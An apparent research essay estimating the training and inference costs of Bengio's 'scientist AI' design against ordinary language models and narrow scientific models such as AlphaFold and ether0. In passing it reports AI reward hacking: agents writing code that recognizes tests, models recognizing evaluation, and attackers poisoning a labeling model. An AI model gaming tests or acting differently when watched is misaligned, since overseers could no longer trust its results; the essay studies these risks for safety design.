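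As a control, LawZero could fine-tune a second copy of the model on the same text in its original form, using ordinary next-token prediction. If both copies lost the same number of points, the scientist AI objective would not be the cause. This would roughly double the training cost, which is affordable at $47,000 a run. Tests with unpublished questions would also help.

If forgetting is the main cause, there may be ways to limit it. In a technical report, Thomson Reuters argues that many institutions could reach frontier performance by continuing to train open-weight models. The company adds safeguards at each stage of training so that a model learns new things without losing old ones, and it reports gains like those usually seen over several generations of models. But these were ordinary language models, and preserving their abilities is probably easier when the training objective stays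 the same.

### Using open weights outside the Predictor

A developer who trains the Predictor from scratch can still save money with open-weight models, because the bound covers only the Predictor. Wiblin suggested using existing language models to label who said what, when and where, and to collect facts that nearly everyone accepts. Bengio replied that this was the plan.

This saves the work of building a separate labeling system, but the labeling still takes computation. If an 8-billion-parameter open-weight model reads all 15 trillion tokens and writes a contextualized version of about the same length, it processes about 30 trillion tokens. At 1.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations per token, that takes 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, or two-thirds as many as training the small Predictor. Labeling 100 billion tokens of fine-tuning text the same way would take only 3.2 × 10<sup>21</sup>.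 Where a web page already lists its author and date, a simple program could do much of the work with far less computation.

The Explainer could also start from an open-weight model, which can already write plausible explanations. Because the Predictor judges every proposal, a biased Explainer would do harm mainly by leaving out the right explanation. Labeling mistakes are more serious because the Predictor treats its records as true. Bengio expects a small percentage of errors to make little difference, but an attacker who could influence the labeling model might introduce errors that are all biased in the same direction.

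## Would efficiency gains made for language models carry over to scientist AI?

Most efficiency gains made for language models would probably carry over to scientist AI. It can use the same networks, chips and raw text as an ordinary language model, so methods that make these cheaper to use should help it too. Under illustrative assumptions, its extra steps might make training two to twelve times as expensive, which would delay the benefit of efficiency gains but not cancel it. The gains least likely to carry over are those from reinforcement learning, which produced much of the progress in AI from 2023 to 2025 but is restricted in Bengio's design.

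### What scientist AI can reuse

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the method works with any network architecture, so improvements to a network's memory, for example, would apply directly. Mixtures of experts, 8-bit arithmetic and compressed attention memory should carry over with little adjustment because they change how a network computes rather than what it learns.

Bengio and colleagues also argue that a good Predictor can do everything an ordinary base model can. If a record begins "Anna wrote: the cat sat on the", the Predictor can assign one probability to the statement "the next word Anna wrote was *mat*", another to "the next word Anna wrote was *sofa*", and so on. Together, these probabilities make up an ordinary model's next-token prediction. To learn the Predictor's task well, a network must therefore retain what it needs for next-token prediction, and Bengio and colleagues expect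 this to take the same architecture, data and compute.

This shows that the information is there, but not that the Predictor can learn or retrieve it as efficiently as an ordinary language model. An ordinary network with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens calculates all their probabilities in one pass, while a Predictor that judged one statement at a time would need 100,000 passes. The Predictor might also learn more slowly, because a language model that reads 1,000 tokens gets about 1,000 corrections, one for each prediction, whereas a model that judges whole statements of 20 tokens gets 50. A developer could probably avoid both problems by training the network to predict tokens as well as statements. But Bengio and colleagues describe preserving the abilities of ordinary models as an engineering requirement, and they haven't tested whether current training methods meet it.

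Distillation would carry over less well. Contextualization treats a stronger model's answer as only a claim, so the answer would enter the data as "model M stated that...". The Predictor could still learn from it, as it learns from a textbook, but wouldn't simply copy the stronger model's behavior. Distillation explains part of why followers catch up so cheaply, so a budget for scientist AI probably shouldn't be based on the fastest estimates of catch-up efficiency.

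### Rewriting the training text

If a language model contextualizes the training text, the cost relative to training the Predictor is:

labeling compute ÷ training compute = (1 + *r*)/3 × (size of labeling model ÷ size of Predictor)

Here *r* is the number of tokens the labeling model writes for each token it reads. The 3 appears because training takes six operations per parameter per token and labeling takes two. The table applies the formula to 15 trillion tokens, at DeepSeek-V3's cost per operation. The larger labeling model is the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters.

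| Labeling model | Rewrites all the text (*r* = 1) | Writes only short tags (*r* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations ($780,000) | 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> ($430,000) |
| 49 billion parameters | 2.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations ($4.8 million) | 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> ($2.6 million) |

These figures are illustrative, and the dollar costs may be too low because chips usually run less efficiently when a model generates text than when it trains. For the 8-billion-parameter Predictor, which costs about $1.2 million to train, a full rewrite by the large model would cost four times as much as training. For a Predictor with 49 billion active parameters, a rewrite by the small model would add only 11%. The labeling model therefore needs to be small compared with the Predictor, which is easier with a large Predictor than with LawZero's first small ones.

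The developer pays for labeling once and can then use the result in any number of training runs. But contextualization adds a source, venue and date to every communication act, and the longer text raises the cost of every run. If these details take 20 tokens, training costs 20% more when each record is a 100-token paragraph and twice as much when each record is a 20-token sentence. So the length of the records could affect the total cost as much as the choice of labeling model.

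### Scoring explanations during training

The Explainer probably adds more to the cost than contextualization does, because the Predictor has to score every statement the Explainer proposes. For each claim, the Explainer proposes at least one statement, that the claim is true.

Suppose the Explainer proposes *k* statements per record, each as long as the record. The Predictor then trains on 1 + *k* times as many tokens. An Explainer of the same size uses two operations per parameter to read or write each of these tokens and six more to train on it. Together the two networks use 14 operations per parameter for each token, instead of six for the Predictor alone, which multiplies the compute by another 2.3.

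| Statements per record (*k*) | Predictor alone | With an equally large Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times ($2.3 million) | 4.7 times ($5.4 million) |
| 4 | 5 times ($5.8 million) | 11.7 times ($13.6 million) |
| 16 | 17 times ($20 million) | 39.7 times ($46 million) |

The dollar figures are for the 8-billion-parameter Predictor, and nobody has published a value for *k*. A developer could reduce the cost by keeping the proposed statements short and using a smaller Explainer. If the records are 100-token paragraphs and the statements are 20-token sentences, four statements per record raise the Predictor's cost 1.8-fold instead of fivefold. An Explainer a tenth of the Predictor's size adds only 13%. With both savings, four statements per record would double the cost of training.

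Bengio's expectation that scientist AI will cost about the same as an ordinary model therefore seems realistic only if *k* is small or the developer finds savings like these. Even so, the extra cost multiplies the price of a run but doesn't change how fast that price falls. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, doubling the price sets a developer back by less than five months, and a 12-fold increase by a little over 16 months.

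### Averaging over explanations

The Explainer also increases the compute needed to run the finished system when the Predictor averages its answers over several sets of proposed statements. Bengio and colleagues compare this averaging to slow, deliberate reasoning, and a single pass through the network to intuition.

Suppose a question comes with 1,000 tokens of context, and each set contains five statements of 20 tokens. A direct answer takes one pass over the context. With averaging, the Explainer reads the context and writes the statements, and then the Predictor reads both the context and the statements. If all the networks are the same size, eight sets would take 3.6 times as much computation as a direct answer, and 300 sets would take 62 times as much.

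The number of sets the system needs depends on the question. Random error in an average halves when the number of samples quadruples, so a few sets may be enough for a rough estimate, but finding rare explanations takes far more. If an explanation should have a probability of 1% and each set has a 1% chance of including it, eight sets will miss it 92% of the time. It takes about 300 sets to reduce that to 5%. This matters most when the rare explanation is that an AI agent's harmless-looking action is part of an attack. A better Explainer would search specifically for such explanations, and the Predictor could then give them the correct low probability.

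Today's reasoning models also write hundreds or thousands of tokens before they answer, so a scientist AI that used eight sets of explanations wouldn't be unusually expensive by comparison.

### How well the inference method scales

The Explainer relies on amortized inference, which moves most of the computation needed to find good explanations into training, so the developer pays for it once instead of for every question.

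One version is the generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which Bengio and others introduced in 2021. It builds an object, such as a molecule or a chain of reasoning, step by step, and training makes the probability of producing each object proportional to a score. If one explanation scores three times as high as another, the network should propose it three times as often. Ordinary reinforcement learning would push the network toward proposing only the higher-scoring one. Scientist AI needs to keep the less likely explanation because its answer should reflect how uncertain the evidence is.

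The method has worked on fairly small problems. In a 2022 paper cited by Bengio and colleagues, Tristan Deleu and others used a GFlowNet to infer which variables in a dataset influence which others. They could check its results against the exact answer only for networks of five variables, which allow 29,281 possible diagrams, while networks of twenty allow more than 10<sup>72</sup>. Edward Hu and others have since applied the approach to language models, but each of their tasks was much narrower than explaining the whole internet.

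Two things could make the method harder to scale. First, a network can learn to propose an explanation only after it or some other process has found one like it, and good explanations are rare among all possible sentences. If the network never finds an important one, its answers can look confident and consistent while being wrong. Second, the Explainer would have to learn from scores supplied by the Predictor, which has learned little early in training, so the scores would keep changing as it improves.

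Developers can use scaling laws to predict how much an ordinary language model will improve with ten times the compute. No such law seems to exist for a Predictor trained with an Explainer. Bengio and colleagues assume that the Predictor gets closer to the Bayesian posterior as training continues, but they don't say how quickly, and they leave measuring the remaining error to future work.

That error affects the system's usefulness as well as its accuracy. Bengio and colleagues would decide whether a probability lies within a range by leaving a margin at each end equal to the Predictor's likely error. Suppose a laboratory will release an answer only if the risk of harm is below 1%. If the Predictor's error is at most 0.2 percentage points, the laboratory can release any answer with an estimated risk below 0.8%. If the error could be two percentage points, it can't release any, because even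 an estimate of zero leaves open a risk of 2%. A developer with too little compute might therefore end up with a system that refuses nearly everything.

LawZero could get a first measure of scaling very cheaply. At the Chinchilla paper's ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter and V3's price, training ordinary models with 100 million, 400 million and 1.6 billion parameters would cost about $530 in total. Even if the Explainer made the runs 12 times as expensive, the total would be about $6,400. Small runs can mislead, since some methods behave differently at scale, but they would show whether the Predictor's error falls steadily with compute or stalls.

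### What giving up reinforcement learning might cost

Pretraining loss measures how well a base model predicts text it hasn't seen. It is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. As Kaplan notes, it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Models with the same loss but different abilities therefore give some idea of what later training adds. 机器之心 lists the figures that Kaplan published in December 2026, with capability scores from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index:

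| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

(The two companies measured loss on different text, so OpenAI's losses can't be compared with Anthropic's.)

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although their base models predicted text about equally well. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, which had a clearly better base model, scored only ten points higher than GPT-4o. A scientist AI that could use only improvements in pretraining would have missed most of this progress.

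The comparison probably overstates what reinforcement learning itself contributed, because o1 and o3 also use more computation before they answer. Reinforcement learning trained them to use that computation well, but scientist AI can use extra computation in another way, by sampling explanations from the Explainer. It is unknown whether sampled explanations help as much as a trained chain of reasoning.

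One suggestion is that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, which gives a rough upper estimate of the loss. A developer who gave up all of that gain, and whose training also needed five times as much compute because of the Explainer, would need 50 times the compute of an ordinary developer to reach the same capability. At a sixfold efficiency gain per year, that is a delay of a little over two years.

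Kaplan's argument about limits on AI development supports the same conclusion. If companies agreed to limit pretraining, he expects they would train smaller, cheaper base models and compensate with more reinforcement learning. Scientist AI would instead have to pay for a better base model.

### Pretraining is improving again

The outlook for scientist AI was worse in 2025 than it is now. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) observes from losses OpenAI published in November 2026 that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and reasoning.

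*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, about seven times as fast. Scientist AI could in principle use whatever improvements in networks, data and training methods caused the acceleration, because none of them requires rewarding a model for outcomes.

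Part of the change may be an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. The company tested its models on a small amount of text from its own codebase, and the researcher Toby Ord has suggested that this may explain the shape of the curve. But Anthropic's curve also became steeper. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's loss fell by 0.029 in the 14 months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview, and by another 0.025 in the next seven. Two companies with different test data are unlikely to have made the same mistake, so at least some of the acceleration is probably real.

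In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues more generally for the importance of pretraining, saying that most other AI methods only harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. If he is right, a scientist AI would have most of the underlying ability and would mainly lack some ways of using it. The scores of GPT-4o and o3 show that such ways of using it can still make a large difference.

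### Which rewards the design still allows

Consequence-invariance does not rule out all reinforcement learning. It permits scores that depend only on mathematics or on a fixed record of the past.

Checked proofs are the clearest case. A proof's validity doesn't depend on how anyone uses it, and Bengio and colleagues count proven statements as facts. In one of their examples, the Explainer proposes a proof sketch, which can justify more confidence in a conjecture than the Predictor first gave it. Rewarding the Explainer for sketches that lead to valid proofs seems to be within the rule.

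Bengio and colleagues want training to depend only on a fixed dataset and the prior, but a model that practices on proofs produces its own training data, since its attempts determine which theorems it learns from. The cautious solution is to add the valid proofs to the dataset and train a new Predictor. To keep the safety guarantee, the developer would have to start each new run from random parameters. Five rounds of practice with the 8-billion-parameter model would cost about $5.8 million, even without an Explainer, while an ordinary developer could continue training the same model.

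Computer programs offer a similar opportunity, because the output of a program that has run also counts as a fact. The Predictor can learn to judge whether code will pass its tests, and can separately estimate whether the code does what the user asked. An agent trained only to pass tests may learn to cheat, such as by writing code that recognizes the tests. The Predictor has no incentive to cheat, and a good one would give such code a high probability of passing and a low probability of being what the user wanted.

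Developers can also train the model to predict past events from earlier information. They can't train it on people's approval, because that rewards answers for their effect on the reader, and they can't reward the Predictor for completing tasks on live websites. Simulated tasks are harder to classify because they don't affect the outside world, but the model is still rewarded for bringing about an outcome. The safest approach is probably to record attempts at these tasks and train the Predictor to forecast how they end.

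These distinctions suggest that scientist AI would give up less in mathematics and programming than in acting as an agent. Reinforcement learning seems to have helped most where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. But progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much, according to Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. Whether an action is harmful is often hard to check, so a guardrail trained without reinforcement learning might not be far behind one trained with it.

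Giving up some reinforcement learning also has benefits. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of tasks, and Kaplan acknowledges that a badly designed reward in just one can strengthen unwanted behavior. Better base models also seem to make ordinary AI safer. In Anthropic's automated tests of four models given the same later training, the misaligned behavior score fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested.

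### Would causal explanations generalize better?

Scientist AI might also offset some of its extra cost by learning more from the same data. Wiblin said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that Bengio thinks agents built this way might be more capable than today's because they would reason better.

One fact can explain many records. A chemical compound's toxicity, for example, helps to explain laboratory measurements, research papers, safety labels and news reports in several languages. A model that knows only what people tend to write has to account for each kind of text separately. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect facts about the world to be central to the explanations that best fit the data. They also require the Predictor to use the same causal mechanisms for the past and the future, so what it learns from old cases should help with new ones.

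Knowing the causes can help a model adapt when circumstances change. Suppose there are ten diseases, and each patient has one disease and shows one of ten symptoms. One model stores how common each disease is, which takes nine independent numbers, and how likely each disease is to produce each symptom, which takes another 90. If an epidemic changes how common the diseases are, only the first nine numbers change. Another model stores how common each symptom is and how likely each disease is given that symptom. It fits the original data equally well, but the epidemic could change all 99 of its numbers. In 2019, Bengio and others showed in small simulations that a model with the right causal direction adapts from fewer examples.

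It is still an open question whether this works for statements about the whole world. Bengio and colleagues treat the central role of facts as an assumption to test by experiment. They suggest examining the Explainer's proposals directly, and testing the Predictor on factual statements in fields where the training data contain almost nothing but claims. Ordinary language models are also stronger competitors than the argument implies. A compound's toxicity affects what people write about it, for example, so next-token training already rewards learning many of the same facts, and the Explainer would have to improve on that.

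The improvement would need to be large to offset the extra training compute. If four proposed statements per record make training take five times as much compute per token, the 8-billion-parameter Predictor would have to learn as much from 3 trillion tokens as an ordinary model of the same size learns from 15 trillion to be equally efficient.

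## Are narrow scientific models a cheaper route?

A narrow model is by far the cheapest way to answer a scientific question with AI when the question has a fixed form and there are plenty of good measurements. Training the protein-structure program AlphaFold 2 again would cost about $5,000 at DeepSeek-V3's cost per operation. Such a model has no goals, which is what Bengio wants. But it can't compare theories written in words or judge whether an answer would do harm, so it could be only one part of a scientist AI. General models have begun to do some of the same work.

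### What the best-known models took to train

The last two columns of the table show how many times more training compute two general models take: DeepSeek-V3, at 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and a hypothetical model at 10<sup>26</sup>, the ceiling for most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

| Model | Achievement | Parameters | Training data | Operations | V3 used | A 10<sup>26</sup> model uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
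| AlphaFold 2 (2021) | Predicts many protein structures about as accurately as experiments | 93 million | About 170,000 measured structures | 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 1,100 times more | 33,000 times more |
| Aurora (2024) | Forecasts weather, air quality and ocean waves | 1.3 billion | Over a million hours of weather and climate data | 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 550 | 17,000 |
| GraphCast (2023) | Beat the leading conventional ten-day forecast on most measures | 37 million | 39 years of global weather | 8.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 390 | 12,000 |
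| AlphaFold 3 (2024) | Predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and drugs | Several hundred million | Measured structures of proteins and complexes | 5.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 60 | 1,800 |
| ESM3 (2024) | Designed a new fluorescent protein | 98 billion | 2.8 billion proteins | 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3 | 93 |
| EDEN (2026) | Designed enzymes that insert DNA into human cells | 28 billion | 9.7 trillion DNA letters | 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2 | 61 |
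| Evo 2 (2025) | Predicts the effects of mutations in all kinds of life | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion DNA letters | 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.5 | 45 |

Only ESM3's figure comes directly from its developer. The first four are estimates from the chips and training times that the developers reported, at 40% utilization. DeepMind, for example, trained AlphaFold 2 for about 11 days on 64 of Google's TPU v3 chips:

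64 × 1.23 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second × 950,000 seconds × 40% ≈ 3 × 10<sup>21</sup>

The other two estimates apply the rule of thumb for language models to the model sizes and token counts in *Designing AI-programmable therapeutics with the EDEN family of foundation models* (Munsamy, Ayres and colleagues, 2026) and *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues). According to NVIDIA, which helped to develop Evo 2, the largest version was trained on 2,048 H100 chips. At 40% utilization, 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations would take those chips about a month, so the estimate is plausible.

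At V3's cost per operation, the runs in the table would cost between $5,000 and $3.6 million. The original runs probably cost more, since older chips do less work per dollar. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, which surveys 1,196 models, puts the cost of a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in the "high millions of dollars", while V3's rate gives $1.6 million.

Most biology models are far smaller than Evo 2. Among the models whose training compute Epoch AI could estimate, the lowest figure was 10<sup>17</sup> operations, which a modern chip can do in about four minutes. Universities built the vast majority of the documented models, so a team can enter the field on a small budget. Leading the field may take more money, because companies built a far larger share of the 72 models that Epoch AI considers notable.

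Many developers save money by starting from someone else's weights. They fine-tuned about one in five of the surveyed models from an existing one, most often ESM-2, an open family of protein models. *C3P* (2026), which studies how bacteria control their genes, used an ESM-2 model with 150 million parameters to convert the 26 million proteins in its training data into lists of numbers. That took 8 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, or about $13 at V3's rate.

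The largest biology models are getting more expensive to train, however. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of the top protein language models, which learn from amino-acid sequences much as ordinary language models learn from text, has grown about 3.7-fold a year since 2021. For specialized models such as AlphaFold, the estimate is about 2.2-fold a year since 2022, with a plausible range of 1.1-fold to 7.4-fold.

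### Why a narrow question is cheap

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold 2 always takes a sequence of amino acids and returns the position of each atom. Every example in its training data is directly relevant to that task, and it doesn't have to learn grammar, history or how to follow instructions. When a language model trains on a web page about proteins, most of the computation goes toward predicting the author's choice of words.

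The developers of a narrow model can also build knowledge of the problem into it. If two parts of a protein touch, a mutation in one often survives only if the other changes to match. AlphaFold 2 therefore compares related sequences from many species to find positions that change together, which are probably close to each other in the folded protein. This means the network starts with knowledge that a general model would have to learn.

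GraphCast's task is just as fixed. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours from now. It makes a ten-day forecast in 40 such steps, with each prediction fed back in as input. Because the task never varies, 37 million parameters are enough, a thousandth of the number V3 uses for each token.

Both models' predictions can also be checked, one against structures measured in a laboratory and the other against the actual weather, so the training software can reduce the error directly. Developers don't need to pay people to judge the answers, and they can quickly spot a failed idea in a cheap run. This probably makes the research before the final run cheaper too, although compute figures for final runs can't confirm that.

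The models near the bottom of the table cost hundreds of times more because they address more open-ended questions. Evo 2 learns to predict the next letter of DNA from bacteria, plants, animals and other organisms, and biologists can use it for many tasks. Language models do much the same with text, and Evo 2 cost about as much to train as V3. Brixi and colleagues also trained a smaller version with 7 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion letters, which would cost about $150,000 at V3's rate. The larger, more expensive version was more sensitive to deletions in some kinds of RNA that regulate genes.

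However, *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological risks, reports that purpose-built tools still outperform large biological models on specific tasks. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* gives some evidence in favor of larger models. While developing GPT-4b micro, a specialized protein model, OpenAI found that larger networks trained on more data improved predictably on computer tests, but it warned that better scores may not mean better laboratory results.

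### Who paid for the data

Compute was a tiny part of AlphaFold 2's full cost. Its training data came mainly from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where researchers have deposited measured structures since 1971. Determining one structure is commonly said to cost about $100,000 on average. At that price, 170,000 structures cost $17 billion, over three million times as much as the training run. Governments paid for most of this work over five decades, for reasons other than training AI.

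GraphCast had a similar advantage. It learned from a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts built by combining decades of satellite, balloon and ground measurements with a conventional physics model. Anyone can download these data. A small developer can therefore train a good weather model for the price of a used car, but only because weather services spent decades collecting observations.

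Where no public archive exists, somebody has to build one. Basecamp Research collects genetic material from environments around the world, and had more than 10 billion new genes from over a million new species when it trained EDEN. Munsamy and colleagues attribute much of the model's ability to this data. In laboratory tests, 63.2% of its designs for one kind of DNA-inserting enzyme worked, as did 97% of its designs for small proteins that kill microbes. A rival that could afford EDEN's $2.6 million of compute would still lack the data, because the collection isn't available to download.

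Epoch AI concludes that data availability and quality seem to limit biological AI more than compute does. If so, the efficiency gains that matter for general models matter little for biological ones. A sixfold fall in compute would save about $4,000 on AlphaFold 2 and $3 million on Evo 2, but it would not produce any new measurements.

Missing data can also make a narrow model fail without warning. The developers of Evo 2 left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data to make the model harder to misuse. When they tested it on proteins from human viruses, its predictions did not correlate with how well the mutated proteins worked. An accidental gap in the data would have the same effect. NTI reports that biological foundation models still struggle with cases that differ significantly from their training data.

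### A chemistry model built on open weights

FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, built a model that falls between AlphaFold and a general model. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes this model, ether0, which takes a question in English, reasons in English and answers with a molecule. FutureHouse started from Mistral Small, an open-weight model with 24 billion parameters from the French company Mistral, and did no extra pretraining on chemistry.

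The answers are in SMILES, a notation for writing molecules as strings of characters (ethanol is CCO), which lets a language model handle them as text. FutureHouse assembled 640,730 problems, such as changing a molecule to make it dissolve more easily, predicting the product of a reaction, or working out a molecule's structure from its formula and some facts about the organism that makes it.

Training had four stages:

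1. DeepSeek-R1 attempted some of the problems, and Mistral Small shortened its reasoning. FutureHouse fine-tuned the model on 14,021 of the results. R1 solved fewer than 1% of the problems on many tasks, so the aim was to teach the style of reasoning rather than the right answers.
2. FutureHouse made seven copies of the model and used reinforcement learning to turn each into a specialist in one group of tasks.
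3. It collected 186,010 examples of the specialists' reasoning, mostly from correct answers, and fine-tuned a single model on them.
4. That model went through reinforcement learning on all the tasks together.

In the reinforcement learning stages, the model wrote several answers to the same problem and a checking program scored each one, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The software then compared each score *r* with the others in its group:

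advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two answers out of eight are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The software makes the right answers more likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns almost nothing. Up to 90% of the groups in a batch had such uniform results, so FutureHouse kept a list of problems that had recently produced mixed results and returned to them more often.

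The fourth stage used 384 H100 chips for four days, or about 37,000 chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $74,000. The seven specialists used 24 to 72 chips each. If all of them had used 72 chips for four days, they would have added about $97,000. Voltage Park, a computing company, donated much of the computing.

This is cheap because Mistral had already paid for the pretraining. If Mistral Small was trained on 10 trillion tokens (an assumption), its pretraining took about 1.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which would cost $2.3 million at V3's rate. A chemistry model that reasons in words needs a general model's command of language, so training one from scratch would cost far more than AlphaFold 2 did.

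On problems that ask for a new molecule or reaction, ether0 was more accurate than four human contractors, chemistry-specific language models, and general models such as Claude and o1. The contractors could use drawing software but could not search the internet. On multiple-choice questions, ether0 scored 50.1%, slightly below o1's 52.2%. When each question came with one worked example, ether0 beat all the general models tested.

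ether0 also needed surprisingly little data. The Molecular Transformer, a specialized program for predicting reactions, scored 64.1% after training on nearly 480,000 reactions, while ether0 reached 70% after only 46,000. When FutureHouse retrained the Molecular Transformer on ether0's smaller set of about 60,000, it never got above 30%. General pretraining seems to have replaced a large amount of chemical data, which is encouraging for fields that have no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank.

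These comparisons somewhat favor ether0. FutureHouse trained and tested it on the same kinds of problems, and the general models date from 2025 or earlier, so they are much weaker than today's. Narayanan and colleagues don't expect ether0 to do well in inorganic chemistry, and the training removed Mistral Small's ability to hold a conversation or follow general instructions.

ether0 also isn't a scientist AI. It produces a molecule instead of a probability, and it learned through rewards. Most of those rewards came from fixed programs or recorded experiments, which Bengio's rules would probably allow. For changes in solubility, however, the judge was another neural network, so ether0 learned to propose molecules that this network rated as soluble. In some open-ended tasks, the model drifted toward molecules with features that chemists would avoid. FutureHouse filtered these out of the third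 stage, but still had to add a bonus for good-quality molecules late in the fourth.

### General models in the laboratory

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that GPT-6 models can design proteins using only reasoning and ordinary computer code. This challenged the idea that such work needs a specialized model. In the main laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five target proteins, some of which are important in disease.

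Specialized models still turned the shapes into sequences of amino acids and chose which candidates to test, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). Of 322 designs that the protein company Onava made and tested, 35 bound to their targets. According to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), 18 of the 35 were for a single target, IL-17A. Only one design worked for the hardest target, TrkA.

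OpenAI also compared its models with specialized ones on computer tests:

| Task | OpenAI's models | Specialized model |
|---|---|---|
| Small proteins that bind a target (laboratory) | 10.9%, with help from specialized models | 19% (RFdiffusion, in its original paper) |
| Building a protein around a fixed fragment (computer) | 43.7% (unreleased model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a given overall fold (computer) | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
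| Fitting a small molecule to a protein (computer) | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

The first row matters most because it comes from real proteins, but the comparison isn't fair. The two campaigns shared only some targets, and RFdiffusion dates from 2023. OpenAI's models did better on the computer tests, though oaoage notes that they may have memorized parts of some benchmarks. But on the test with a fixed fragment, only the unreleased model beat RFdiffusion, and GPT-6.2 scored slightly below it.

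GPT-6.2 did better when it had an existing protein to improve. It redesigned the binding regions of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions still bound their target. It remains weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, which is AlphaFold's task. Specialized models therefore seem to keep their lead longest where a large archive of data covers exactly the task they were built for.

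General models are improving quickly even at tasks like these. GPT-5.6 scored 0.41 on ranking mutations by their effect on a protein's stability, and GPT-6.2 scored 0.57. A nonprofit that spends two years on a narrow model might find that a general model can by then do the same task well enough.

In August 2026, Anthropic tested a different arrangement, in which a general model uses specialized ones as tools. *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Claude chose, installed and ran openly available programs for designing proteins and predicting how they fit together. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made and tested the designs. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 (27%) bound to their targets, and Claude found at least one working design for 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable measurements.

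Claude's share of the credit is hard to determine. The programs it ran contained most of the knowledge about proteins, and their developers had already shown that the programs work. Claude did the planning, choosing which programs and settings to use and which candidates to send. A human expert could have done the same, but more slowly. Vonk therefore describes Claude as operating the tools rather than replacing them.

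For a laboratory, the price of using a model matters more than what it cost to train. GPT-6 may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but OpenAI spreads that over all its customers, and a biologist pays only for queries. RFdiffusion and Evo 2 are free to download. Even if a narrow scientist AI were cheap to train, it would therefore have to be better than tools that laboratories can already use for little or nothing.

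OpenAI has one of the best general models, but it evidently also still sees a market for a narrower one. In September 2026, *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* announced that the company's specialized life sciences model was leaving research preview, with access for approved organizations around the world.

### Is a narrow model a scientist AI?

In some respects, AlphaFold and GraphCast fit Bengio's design better than any language model. Their training is consequence-invariant because they learn only from a fixed record of the past. Their data are measurements, so the developer doesn't have to pay for contextualization. Some narrow models also give probabilities. GenCast, DeepMind's successor to GraphCast, produces many possible forecasts for the same week. If 15 out of 50 contain a storm, the chance of a storm is about 30%.

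But a model's probabilities may not be the ones a scientist needs. Evo 2 calculates how likely a DNA sequence is, given the genomes it was trained on. Biologists use this to find harmful mutations, because evolution tends to remove them and the model therefore gives sequences containing them low probabilities. If a mutation makes a sequence a thousand times less likely, that is a warning sign, but it doesn't mean the mutation has a 99.9% chance of causing disease, because it might be rare but harmless.

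A scientific tool should also propose explanations. Suppose a promising drug fails in mice. It may not bind to its target, it may break down before it gets there, the target may have little to do with the disease, or the batch may have been impure. AlphaFold 3 can help assess the first possibility, but it can't list the others, estimate how likely each is, or suggest the experiment that would best distinguish them. Much of the evidence for those judgments is in papers and laboratory notes, so a system that weighs it has to understand language.

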